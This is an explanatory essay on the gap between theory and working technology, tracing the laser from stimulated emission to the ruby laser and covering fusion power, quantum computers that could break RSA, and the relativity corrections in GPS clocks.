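ρ = (A/B) / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

This has the form of Planck's law for the light from a hot body, which experiments had already confirmed. Without stimulated emission, the −1 disappears and the law fails at high temperatures.

The new light travels in the same direction as the light that triggered it, so a beam can grow as it crosses the gas. But atoms in the lower state also absorb the beam, so the net gain is proportional to N₂ − N₁, the number of atoms in the upper state minus the number in the lower state. A laser therefore needs a population inversion, meaning N₂ is greater than N₁. Heat cannot produce this, because the ratio N₂/N₁ approaches 1 as the temperature rises but never exceeds it. At room temperature, about one atom in 10³⁰ has enough energy to emit red light.

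Even with an inversion, one trip through the gas usually adds very little light, so mirrors send the beam back and forth. If the light gains 5 percent on each pass and loses 2 percent at each mirror, each pass multiplies it by about 1.03. After 500 passes, which take less than two millionths of a second in a tube a metre long, it is over a million times stronger. If each mirror lost 6 percent instead, the light would die away. Radio engineers had been using the same principle, called feedback, in valve oscillators since about 1912.

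### Near misses

Physicists understood the first half of this recipe in the 1920s. Lukishova (2010) collects the evidence in *Valentin A. Fabrikant*. Richard Tolman wrote in 1924 that excited molecules could reinforce a beam, and Hendrik Kramers wrote the next year that light passing through enough of them would grow stronger. In 1928 Hans Kopfermann and Rudolf Ladenburg measured how excited atoms in a neon tube changed the way the gas bent light, and found that the effect grew as they raised the current. In a footnote they gave the condition for a population inversion and added that achieving it would require a selective way of exciting the atoms. They did not repeat the suggestion, and few people seem to have read it.

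Valentin Fabrikant, who studied gas discharges in Moscow, went further in his 1939 thesis. He proposed adding molecules to the gas to empty the lower state, so that the beam would leave the tube stronger than it entered. But he wanted to prove that stimulated emission exists, not to build a light source, and he left the idea out of his list of main results. The war then interrupted his research. In June 1951 he and two colleagues applied for a Soviet patent on amplifying radiation from radio waves to ultraviolet, and this time they suggested passing the beam repeatedly through the same gas. The patent office rejected the application in 1955, reversed its decision in 1958 and published a description only in 1959. His group also reported amplifying light by about 10 percent in mercury vapour, but physicists at Oxford later traced the apparent gain to a flaw in the light detector.

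In the United States, Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a population inversion in a lithium fluoride crystal in 1950, using the magnetism of its nuclei. They had no plans to amplify anything with it.

### From radar to the maser

Charles Townes, a physicist who had designed radar bombing systems at Bell Labs during the war, supplied the missing half. Wartime engineers had found that radar with a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres reached only about 15 miles, because water vapour absorbed the waves. Townes and others used this kind of absorption to develop microwave spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by the microwaves they absorb. Surplus radar parts were cheap, and the field grew quickly. According to *Amazing Light*, an article by the historian Joan Bromberg in Invention & Technology, one pioneer of the field knew of a single paper on the subject from before the war and at least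 100 from the first few years afterward.

Townes, by then at Columbia University, wanted shorter waves for spectroscopy, and the Navy wanted them for compact radar. Manufacturers could not build valves small enough to produce them. On 26 April 1951, before a Navy committee meeting on the problem, Townes sat on a park bench in Washington and worked out that excited molecules could produce the waves inside a metal cavity of the right size. The cavity would reflect the microwaves back through the molecules, as a laser's mirrors do with light.

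He chose ammonia, partly because he could get an inversion without having to excite the molecules. A microwave photon with a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres carries so little energy that, at room temperature, almost half of the relevant ammonia molecules are already in the upper state. An uneven electric field pushes the lower-state molecules out of a beam, and the excited ones continue into the cavity. In April 1954 his student James Gordon got the device to generate microwaves by itself, with a power of about 10 billionths of a watt. They called it a maser, an acronym with "microwave" where "laser" has "light".

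Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer, had independently worked out a similar amplifier and presented it in 1952. He left out the cavity, calculated that the effect would be tiny, and dropped the idea. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov had a maser working in Moscow in 1955.

### The optical maser

Radio engineers had always moved to shorter wavelengths in small steps, so most physicists expected to do the same after microwaves. In September 1957 Townes wrote down an equation for the inversion that a maser needs and found that it hardly depended on the wavelength. He could therefore go directly to visible light, for which good lamps and mirrors already existed.

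The cavity was the remaining problem. A maser cavity is about as wide as one wavelength. For light, that meant a box less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which nobody could machine. Arthur Schawlow, Townes's brother-in-law, suggested a long tube with a mirror at each end and open sides, so that only light travelling along the axis would stay inside. Opticians had used facing mirrors like these, called a Fabry–Pérot étalon, for generations. Townes recalled in a public lecture, *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences* (1993), that he had known all about the device but somehow hadn't thought of it. Gordon Gould, a Columbia graduate student, had written down a similar design in November 1957, along with the name laser.

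Schawlow and Townes published their design in December 1958, and at least half a dozen laboratories set out to build one. Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, chose pink ruby, which Schawlow had publicly ruled out. The chromium ions in pink ruby are normally in the lower state of the laser transition, so more than half of them have to be excited before the ruby can lase. An experimenter at Westinghouse had also estimated that only about 1 percent of the absorbed light put ions into the right state. Maiman distrusted that figure, measured the efficiency himself and found it much higher. He put a small ruby rod with silvered ends inside a spiral photographic flash lamp, and on 16 May 1960 it produced pulses of laser light.

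Maiman succeeded 17 months after the Schawlow and Townes paper. Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988) counts five working varieties of laser by the end of 1960. So many teams probably could not have succeeded so fast if the main obstacle had been a missing material.

### Why nobody had done it sooner

Bromberg argues that the ingredients came together because radar work forced physicists to learn electrical engineering. Before the war, the people who built oscillators had never heard of stimulated emission, and those who knew about it did not think about oscillators. Townes gave the same account in his lecture and said none of the individual ideas behind the maser was new.

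The best evidence for this is that the three groups that independently thought of the maser, at Columbia, in Maryland and in Moscow, all worked on microwave spectroscopy. Townes adds that people with a background in microwave or radio spectroscopy built all the first lasers. He also recalls that Niels Bohr and John von Neumann told him his maser could not produce such a pure frequency, because each molecule spent too little time in the cavity. They were applying the uncertainty principle to single molecules, whereas radio engineers knew that strong feedback sharpens a frequency. Von Neumann changed his mind within about fifteen minutes. Townes had both kinds of training, so the story flatters him, but it shows that brilliant physicists could know every principle involved and still miss the result.

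A rival explanation is that the equipment did not exist before 1945. This works fairly well for the maser, which relied on radar parts, although some microwave equipment existed earlier. Marshall, in *The Invention of the Laser*, cites a 1934 paper by Claud Cleeton and Neal Williams, who had measured how ammonia absorbs waves of about a centimetre. The explanation works badly for the laser, which needs no microwave equipment. Radar mattered to the laser mainly because the people who built the laser had trained on radar work.

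Nobody in the 1930s had a use for a laser in mind, either. Even after the war, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse gave up microwave spectroscopy because they saw little value in it. After Townes had worked on the maser for almost two years, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, the former and then-current heads of his department, told him to stop wasting its money, as he recalled in *Development of the physics of microwaves* (Townes, 2010). Money was easy to get once the military had a reason to pay. Gould's employer asked the Pentagon's new research agency for $300,000 to develop his laser and received $999,000. Strong demand for pure beams of light in 1935 might have brought the two groups together earlier. But the Navy wanted shorter microwaves, and the first maser did not meet that demand because it worked at 1.25 centimetres, a wavelength for which generators were already on sale. Demand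 brought funding for the search, but finding the maser took somebody with both kinds of knowledge.

A review in Times Higher Education gives a third reason, that physicists had learned to study atoms in equilibrium and neglected the excited states that a laser depends on. This fits Fabrikant's colleagues better than Fabrikant himself, who by 1939 had thought carefully about leaving equilibrium but whose thesis lacked optical feedback.

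### A laser in the 1930s

The American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* says that scientists could have built a laser in the 1930s. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, agrees, and gives the helium–neon laser as an example of one they could have built with the technology of the time.

They are probably right, but the neon tube with two mirrors is harder to build than it sounds. Ali Javan's group at Bell Labs took more than two years to get the first one working, in December 1960. The group had to find a gas mixture in which excited helium atoms pass their energy to neon, and the gain was small. A silvered mirror absorbs a few percent of the light that hits it, which can be enough to stop a weak laser. Javan's colleague Donald Herriott used mirrors made of many thin transparent layers, which reflect better, and mounted them on hinges to line them up.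 Coating specialists were only beginning to make such layers in the late 1930s.

Ruby may have been the easier route. Auguste Verneuil had published a way to grow synthetic rubies in 1902, and Harold Edgerton was developing electronic flash lamps in the 1930s. Maiman's first ruby, left over from maser work, had poor optical quality but still worked. A team in 1938 would have needed a brighter lamp than most then available and measurements of how ruby's chromium ions store energy. That looks like a few years of work for a good laboratory, if its staff knew what they were trying to make.

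On this view, physicists spent roughly the first 12 of the 44 years working out what stimulated emission implied and finding evidence for it. The next 22, from Ladenburg's footnote to Fabrikant's experiments of about 1950, were almost entirely idle, though the war would have stopped most projects for six of them. The last ten or so went into building the maser and then the laser. If a laser became feasible only with the flash lamps and mirrors of the late 1930s, the idle time was only about 12 years.

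### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Townes recalls in *The first laser* that people called the laser "a solution looking for a problem". Yet in December 1961, only 19 months after Maiman's first pulses, doctors in New York used a ruby laser to destroy a tumour on a patient's retina. By 1962 about 400 companies were doing laser research, but most of today's everyday uses took much longer to develop.

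| Use | First in service | Years after the first laser | Main things it waited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye surgery | 1961 | 1½ | Very little |
| Guided bombs | Early 1970s | About 12 | Reliable lasers and guidance electronics |
| Supermarket barcode scanner | 1974 | 14 | A shared product code; cheap computers |
| Telephone calls through optical fibre | 1977 | 17 | Clear glass; small lasers that run at room temperature |
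| Compact disc | 1982 | 22 | Cheap small lasers; digital chips |

Optical fibre shows how this second lag differed from the first. In the mid-1960s ordinary optical glass absorbed about 99 percent of the light in 20 metres. Charles Kao and George Hockham, in England, argued in 1966 that impurities caused most of the loss, and in 1970 the American company Corning made a fibre in which 1 percent of the light remained after a kilometre. Fibre also needed a small, cheap light source. Four American groups had made lasers from the semiconductor gallium arsenide in 1962, but these needed intense cooling. Such lasers first ran continuously at room temperature in 1970, after researchers learned to sandwich the active layer between layers of a slightly different crystal. Fibre began to replace copper on busy telephone routes in the 1980s, and the first transatlantic fibre cable opened in 1988.

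Money and interest were plentiful throughout this second period, so little time was wasted. Engineers were waiting for better materials and for other industries, much as the makers of transistors had. The first lag occurred because nobody had combined ideas that were already known. A reader in 1938 who knew both the physics journals and the radio journals (or, conceivably, an AI system that had read them) could have written something close to the Schawlow and Townes paper. Reading alone could not have produced the kilometre of clear glass needed in the second period. Delays like the laser's first one also seem to be uncommon. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Brian Potter surveyed a wide range of inventions and found that most could not have come much earlier.

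## Fusion power and quantum computers: known principles, unfinished machines

Maiman built a working laser 17 months after Schawlow and Townes published their design. Physicists have known since the 1950s what a fusion reactor has to achieve, and since the 1990s how a quantum computer could break codes. Thousands of people have worked on both, but nobody has yet built a fusion power station or a quantum computer that can break a code that is in everyday use.

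### Fusion in stars, laboratories and bombs

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920 that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium. Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck published the first laboratory observation of fusion in 1934, a year after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. They fired nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at more deuterium. Most of the nuclei slowed down in the target without fusing, so the experiment used far more energy than it released.

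To get more energy out, the fuel has to be so hot that its nuclei keep colliding hard enough to fuse. The United States managed this with the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, 18 years after the Cambridge experiment. A fission bomb supplied the heat and pressure, and the fuel only had to hold together for an instant. A power station has to produce similar conditions without destroying itself, and nobody has built one in the 92 years since the Cambridge experiment.

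### Lawson's condition

The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million. The neutron escapes, but the helium nucleus can stay in the fuel and heat it. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

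In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated what a useful fusion reactor would need. His report was secret, and Britain released it two years later. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) retrace his argument in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. A hot plasma loses energy as radiation. Both this loss and the heating from fusion grow with the square of the density, so the temperature at which they balance is the same at any density. Below that temperature, 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV) or about 50 million degrees, the fuel cannot keep itself hot however good its container is.

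Real containers also leak heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks away. Ignoring radiation, fusion heating balances the leak when

¼n²⟨σv⟩E = 3nT/τ

where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in keV, E is the energy of the helium nucleus, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. Rearranging gives

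nτ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩E)

At 15 keV, about 170 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so

nτ = (12 × 15) / (2.7 × 10⁻²² × 3,500) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰

Including radiation losses raises the required product of density and confinement time to about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A magnetic machine with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, about 250,000 times fewer than the molecules in the same volume of air, must therefore hold its heat for two seconds. If lasers squeeze the fuel to 2 × 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre, a hundred-billionth of a second is enough in this idealised calculation. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives a practical threshold for laser fusion that is about three times higher.

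A machine can make up for low density with a longer confinement time, but nothing makes up for low temperature. Progress charts can mislead because they often multiply density, confinement time and temperature together. By that measure, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States would appear to be breaking even, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV.

Physicists measure a fusion machine's performance by its gain, Q, the energy released by fusion divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 would not be enough for a power station, which would lose energy both in turning heat into electricity and in using that electricity to heat the fuel. In a 2021 survey, Wurzel and Hsu wrote that a station would probably need a gain of about 20 with a magnetic machine or 100 with lasers.

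### Why each lesson takes years

A magnetic field can hold a plasma because charged particles spiral around the field lines. In a straight tube they would leak out at the ends, so most designs bend the tube into a ring. The leading design, the tokamak, was invented in the Soviet Union. It also drives a current through the plasma, which twists the field and stops particles drifting to the wall.

The same current can make the plasma unstable. If a column of plasma bends slightly, its magnetic field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the bend further out. In January 1958 British physicists announced that they had detected neutrons from a ring-shaped machine called ZETA, and hoped they came from hot fuel. Within months they found that the neutrons came from a small number of nuclei accelerated by instabilities, and that the plasma as a whole was much too cold. Tokamaks control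 this instability with a strong magnetic field along the ring. In 1969 a British team took a laser to Moscow and confirmed that a tokamak there had reached about 10 million degrees.

Turbulence still carried heat out of the plasma faster than simple theory predicted. In 1982 a German group found by experiment that a tokamak plasma can switch into a state, called H-mode, that holds its heat about twice as long. No theory had predicted H-mode, and designers now rely on it.

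Confinement also improves with size, so testing the next step usually means building a bigger machine. Engineers began designing the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, in 1973. It first ran in 1983 and set the tokamak record for gain, about two thirds, in 1997. That was still the record in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 survey. JET's later runs, in 2021 and 2023, released more energy, 59 and 69 megajoules, but at gains of 0.33 and 0.37, because researchers were testing longer pulses for a successor. Transistor researchers in 1950 could grow and test another crystal within days.

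The wall is a separate problem. Neutrons carry 80 percent of the energy and pass straight through the magnetic field. They knock atoms in the wall out of place, which gradually weakens it. Engineers have no test source that matches the neutron exposure of a working power station. The inner surface must also survive heat without contaminating the plasma. Tungsten resists heat well, but its heavy atoms radiate strongly if they get into the plasma. Beryllium radiates much less but wears away faster. JET stopped for nearly two years from 2009 so that workers could replace its carbon tiles with beryllium and tungsten.

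### More energy out than in

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the beams delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, according to Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022). The ratio of energy released to energy delivered, called the gain, was 1.5, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment.

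The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, though, so the fusion energy was only about 1 percent of the electricity used. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* notes that the gain was around 10 relative to the energy that reached the capsule. All three figures are correct, but only the comparison with the grid measures how close the machine is to a power station.

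NIF's builders designed its laser for maximum power rather than efficiency. By April 2025 it had reached a gain of 4.13, when the fusion energy released was only about 3 percent of the electricity the laser used. More efficient lasers would help a great deal. But even if a laser turned 10 percent of its electricity into light, and turbines turned 40 percent of the fusion heat back into electricity, a gain of 25 would only replace the electricity used. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires roughly once a day.

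### ITER and the private machines in late 2026

ITER, a tokamak that seven partners are building in southern France, will have nearly ten times the volume of any existing one. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds, but it will not generate electricity.

In 2016, managers of the ITER fusion reactor planned a brief first test in 2025 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2035. The schedule in ITER (2024) moves the start of research to 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation to 2039. ITER blamed the pandemic, optimistic planning, and faults in components that nobody had made before. The delay adds €5 billion to the cost, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

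The time went into repairs. Inspectors found tiny cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, and from 2023 to July 2026 contractors removed about 11 kilometres of pipe and made replacements. Correcting the edges of the vacuum vessel's sections so that welders could join them took another three years, according to ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026).

Assembly has since sped up. The ring consists of nine modules. Workers needed 18 months to assemble the first and had to remove it from the pit for repair 14 months after installing it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. The second took just over six months. By July 2026 six modules were in place, almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to ITER (2026). Workers lowered the seventh between two others on 25 and 26 November, with less than 5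 centimetres of clearance on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by the middle of 2027, after which welders can close the ring.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC. Its magnets use high-temperature superconducting tape, which manufacturers learned to make in long lengths only in the late 2000s. The plasma pressure that a magnetic field can hold grows with the square of the field's strength, and at a given temperature fusion power grows with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give sixteen times the power from each cubic metre of plasma. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla in the middle of the plasma, compared with 5.3 tesla in ITER.

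Commonwealth Fusion Systems once aimed to run SPARC in 2025. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published on the company's website in August 2026, Shankland (2026) expected SPARC to operate "in coming months". SPARC is designed for a gain above 10. Engineers have tested 13 of its main magnets, which removed the risk that most worried outside reviewers but could not show how the plasma will behave. The company raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

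Helion, a company valued at $15.5 billion, has promised electricity sooner than its rivals. Neuhauser (2026) found in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company had quietly weakened those promises. Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to produce net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. The company now aims only to demonstrate some electricity from fusion. Its first power plant is still due to "begin initial operations" in 2028, but an executive said the plant would not reach its full output of 50 megawatts that year.

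Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Helion's Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted Helion's assumption that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the nuclei cool, and more efficiently than past machines did. A measured energy balance from Polaris would do more to settle the argument than either side's calculations.

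### What a quantum computer is for

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, objects such as single atoms that can be in a combination of both states. Describing 50 qubits can take about 10¹⁵ numbers, so quantum systems are hard to simulate on ordinary computers. Paul Benioff described a quantum-mechanical computer in 1980, and Richard Feynman soon suggested using one for such simulations. Few people worked on the idea for the next decade.

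That changed in 1994, when Peter Shor, at Bell Labs, published a way to factor large numbers. The widely used RSA encryption system relies on factoring being hard. An RSA-2048 key contains a 2,048-bit number, 617 decimal digits long, that is the product of two secret primes.

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and list the remainders. These are 1, 7, 4, 13 and then 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. The pattern for a 617-digit number is far too long to find this way. A quantum computer works on all the powers in combination and makes the wrong answers cancel like overlapping waves, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the pattern's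 length.

### Why one good qubit takes hundreds of bad ones

Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb qubits. A good qubit today might fail about once in a thousand operations, but factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions of operations. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by copying it and taking a majority vote. But quantum mechanics forbids copying a qubit in an unknown state, so some physicists in the early 1990s thought large quantum computers were impossible.

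Shor published a way around the problem in 1995. His code spreads the information in one logical qubit, the reliable one that the program uses, over nine physical qubits. The machine then checks whether neighbouring qubits agree, which shows where an error has occurred without revealing the information itself. In the later surface code, which many designs use, the failure rate of a logical qubit is roughly

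0.1 × (p/p₀)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the failure rate of the physical qubits, p₀ is a threshold of about 1 percent, and d is the code distance, which measures the size of the code. A logical qubit needs about d² physical qubits to hold its information. If p is above the threshold, adding qubits makes things worse.

*Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) works through a deliberately simple example of breaking RSA-2048 with 4,096 logical qubits. It estimates about 34 billion operations, which across all the logical qubits gives around 10¹⁴ chances for an error. If the physical error rate, p, is 0.1 percent, a code distance of 27 lowers the failure rate to about 10⁻¹⁵. Each logical qubit then needs 27², or 729, physical qubits, and the whole machine needs about 3 million. Including the qubits that carry out the error checks would nearly double that number.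 If p were 0.5 percent instead, the distance would have to be 93, and each logical qubit would need about 8,600 physical qubits, roughly 12 times as many.

### The gap in late 2026

In 2024, 29 years after Shor's code, Google showed that surface-code errors fall as the code grows, roughly halving at each step. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) describes the same kind of improvement in a machine that uses atoms as qubits. Ivezic's *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (2026) reports a larger improvement on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, where errors fell about twelvefold at each step. Helios reached a failure rate of one in 200,000, which Hughes calls a record in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (2026). Ivezic considers speed the main constraint now.

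Counts of logical qubits are harder to compare. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the company Infleqtion got 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms with a code that only detects errors. Such a machine has to discard a faulty run and start again, which is impractical for a calculation lasting days. By contrast, Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation with 70 error-corrected logical qubits.

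The target has moved closer as well. Estimates of the machine needed to factor an RSA-2048 key have fallen steeply:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Type of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day | Surface code |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Surface code |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
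| November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Surface code |
| November 2026 | 51,703 | 13.5 hours | Cat qubits |

The November figures come from *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), which reduces the work to just under a billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive three-qubit operation, on 2,358 logical qubits. Other designs fall in between. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 67,000 to 102,000 atoms. The 10,000 in its title applies only to other problems.

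The lowest figures depend on hardware that does not yet exist at scale. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that strongly suppresses one of the two basic kinds of error, the bit flip, in which 0 and 1 change places. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes no bit flips, which in practice means about one per qubit per century. If they happen once an hour, the number of qubits required roughly doubles, to 45,000.

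On the surface-code estimate, a code-breaking machine needs about 10,000 times as many physical qubits as Helios has and 34 times as many logical qubits as Rojas reports. Each gate must also fail less than once in a billion times, a failure rate at least 5,000 times lower than the Helios record. Four more twelvefold improvements would be more than enough to reach that rate, but each requires a larger code. A single machine must meet all three requirements at once and keep running for days.

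Theory has greatly shortened this lag. Between 2012 and 2025, better algorithms and error-correcting codes cut the surface-code estimate of the number of qubits needed about a thousandfold, without requiring better qubits. Theory can't lower Lawson's condition for fusion in a comparable way, because that condition depends on how readily nuclei fuse.

### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
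|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, 1955: control of fusion energy | By 1975 | No power station by 2026 |
| US plan, 1976: demonstration power plant, with maximum funding | 1990 | Congress never provided the money |
| US expert panel, 2002: a simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | About 2023 |
| NIF's managers, 2009: a gain above 1 | 2012 | December 2022 |
| ITER, 2016: deuterium–tritium operation | 2035 | Now planned for 2039 |
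| Helion, 2021: net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Not by September 2026 |

Forecasters in both fields were too optimistic, often by a decade or more. Their most common mistake was probably assuming that the next machine would work as designed. NIF had a building, a laser and steady funding in 2009, but its physicists needed another 13 years to learn how to crush the capsule evenly enough. Forecasts about factoring, however, were too pessimistic about quantum computers. Anyone who took the 2012 estimate as fixed would have thought RSA-2048 far safer from them than it now looks.

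### Serial steps or thin funding

Supporters of fusion often attribute its delay to a lack of funding. The American plan of 1976 projected a demonstration plant in 1990 at the highest level of spending, in 2005 at a moderate level, and never at the lowest. By the 1990s, actual spending, adjusted for inflation, was below even the lowest level. In 1991 the United States cancelled a tokamak meant to produce a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion reactions. The long gap after JET's 1997 record is good evidence for the funding explanation, because governments had designs for larger machines but did not build them.

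The other reading is that the steps had to come in order. Nobody could have designed ITER sensibly before H-mode and JET's results, and ITER's workers cut the time to assemble a module by about two thirds only after learning from the first one. Extra money could have paid for spare components and rival designs, but engineers in 1976 still would not have known which faults to expect. NIF's attempts failed for a decade even after it had the money.

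For fusion, both explanations seem partly right. A better-funded programme could plausibly have built a machine with a gain of 10 one or two decades earlier, using the niobium magnets of the time. A power station would still have had to wait for tests of walls, fuel supply and reliability, many of which need such a machine. SPARC shows how fast a well-funded team can build, since the company building it was founded only in 2018. But the team started with fifty years of tokamak data and a superconducting tape that earlier builders could not buy.

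Thin funding explains less of the delay in quantum computing than in fusion. The early idle years had more to do with the lack of a known use. Since the mid-2010s, companies and governments have spent billions of dollars on superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms at once, much as Groves paid for several routes to the bomb. Engineers can also make and test a new chip in months, whereas a new tokamak takes a decade. Faster learning may explain why quantum hardware has improved so much since 2024, while JET's 1997 record for tokamak gain still stands.

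## Relativity: what it gave to satellite navigation and nuclear energy

Theory has clearly brought code-breaking quantum computers closer, but engineers might have managed to build satellite navigation and the atomic bomb without relativity. Relativity is probably the theory people most often credit with changing everyday life, usually because of these two technologies.

Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It assumes that the speed of light is the same for everyone moving steadily, which implies that a moving clock runs slow and that mass is a form of energy. General relativity, which he completed in 1915, treats gravity as a bending of space and time, so a clock close to a heavy body runs slower than one far away.

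### The clock calculation

Satellites in the American Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from each satellite. Light travels 3 metres in 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so the satellites' clocks must agree to within a few nanoseconds.

A GPS satellite orbits about 26,560 kilometres from the Earth's centre at v = 3.87 kilometres per second. Its speed slows its clock by the fraction

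v²/2c² = 3.87² / (2 × 299,792²) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹

where c is the speed of light. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the clock loses 7.2 microseconds (millionths of a second).

Gravity is weaker at that height, which speeds the clock up by

(GM/c²) × (1/R − 1/r) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, R is its radius (6,371 kilometres) and r is the radius of the orbit. GM/c² is only 4.4 millimetres. The clock gains 45.7 microseconds a day from this effect, so the net gain is about 38.5. A fuller calculation in *Introducing Relativity in Global Navigation Satellite Systems* gives 38.58 microseconds, in which light travels about 11.6 kilometres.

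Whether a satellite's clock runs fast or slow relative to clocks on the ground depends on its orbit. According to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, a review by the physicist Neil Ashby, the effects of speed and gravity cancel at about 9,545 kilometres from the Earth's centre. In lower orbits, such as the Space Shuttle's, the effect of speed is larger and clocks run slow.

### The 1977 test

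The US Naval Research Laboratory launched NTS-2, which carried the first caesium atomic clocks in orbit, on 23 June 1977. According to Ashby, the people involved knew the clock would need a correction but were unsure of its size and even its direction, and some doubted relativity mattered at all. The engineers therefore fitted a frequency synthesizer, a circuit that could slow the clock's output by the predicted amount, and left it off at first.

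The clock ran uncorrected for about 20 days. It gained 442.5 parts in a trillion on clocks on the ground, about 1 percent less than the prediction of 446.5 that Ashby gives. The laboratory's own report, *Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS 2 Satellite* (Easton, Buisson and McCaskill, 1978), gives a prediction of 445.0 and raises the measurement to 443.1 to allow for an error in the ground station's clock in Panama. Those figures differ by less than half a percent. The engineers turned on the correction on 3 August.

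For later satellites, technicians made the correction at the factory by setting the clock to 10.22999999543 megahertz, so that in orbit it would appear from the ground to run at 10.23.

### Did GPS need relativity?

Ignoring relativity would cause GPS errors of about 10 kilometres a day and soon make the system "utterly worthless for navigation", according to a popular explanation from Ohio State University. *Relativity and the Global Positioning System* (Ashby, 2002) also presents general relativity as essential to everyday uses of GPS.

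The size of the clock error is right, but GPS World's *Inside the box* explains why it would hardly affect positions. A receiver's cheap clock is usually wrong by far more than 38 microseconds, so the receiver uses signals from four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its own clock error. If every satellite clock ran ahead by the same amount, all the distances would come out too short by the same amount, and the receiver would treat this as part of its own clock error. The satellites move only about 15 centimetres in 38 microseconds. With daily clock updates from the ground, the position would still be good.

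People who use GPS to set clocks expect accuracy of about 100 nanoseconds, so they would have had a serious problem. The orbits are also slightly elliptical, so each clock speeds up and slows down at different times from the others. In an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.02, the clock can be 45 nanoseconds ahead or behind, which shifts the measured distance by up to about 15 metres. This error differs between satellites, so a receiver cannot absorb it as it does the steady drift.

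Engineers could have found both errors by measurement, though. A GPS clock is stable to about one part in 10¹³ over a day, and the steady drift is more than 4,000 times larger, so any clock good enough for GPS would have revealed it within a day. The variation around an elliptical orbit repeats about every 12 hours, so engineers could have fitted a curve to it. *A Satellite Observation of the Relativistic Doppler Shift* (1969) had already reported this kind of variation in 1966 data from another satellite.

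Rubidium clocks can jump in frequency during launch, so GPS operators commonly skip the factory setting and instead measure each clock in orbit and broadcast the correction it needs. The early factory setting was also slightly wrong because it left out the effect of the Earth's rotation, which is about 0.1 microseconds a day. Managers learned of the mistake in the early 1980s and took eight years to change the specification.

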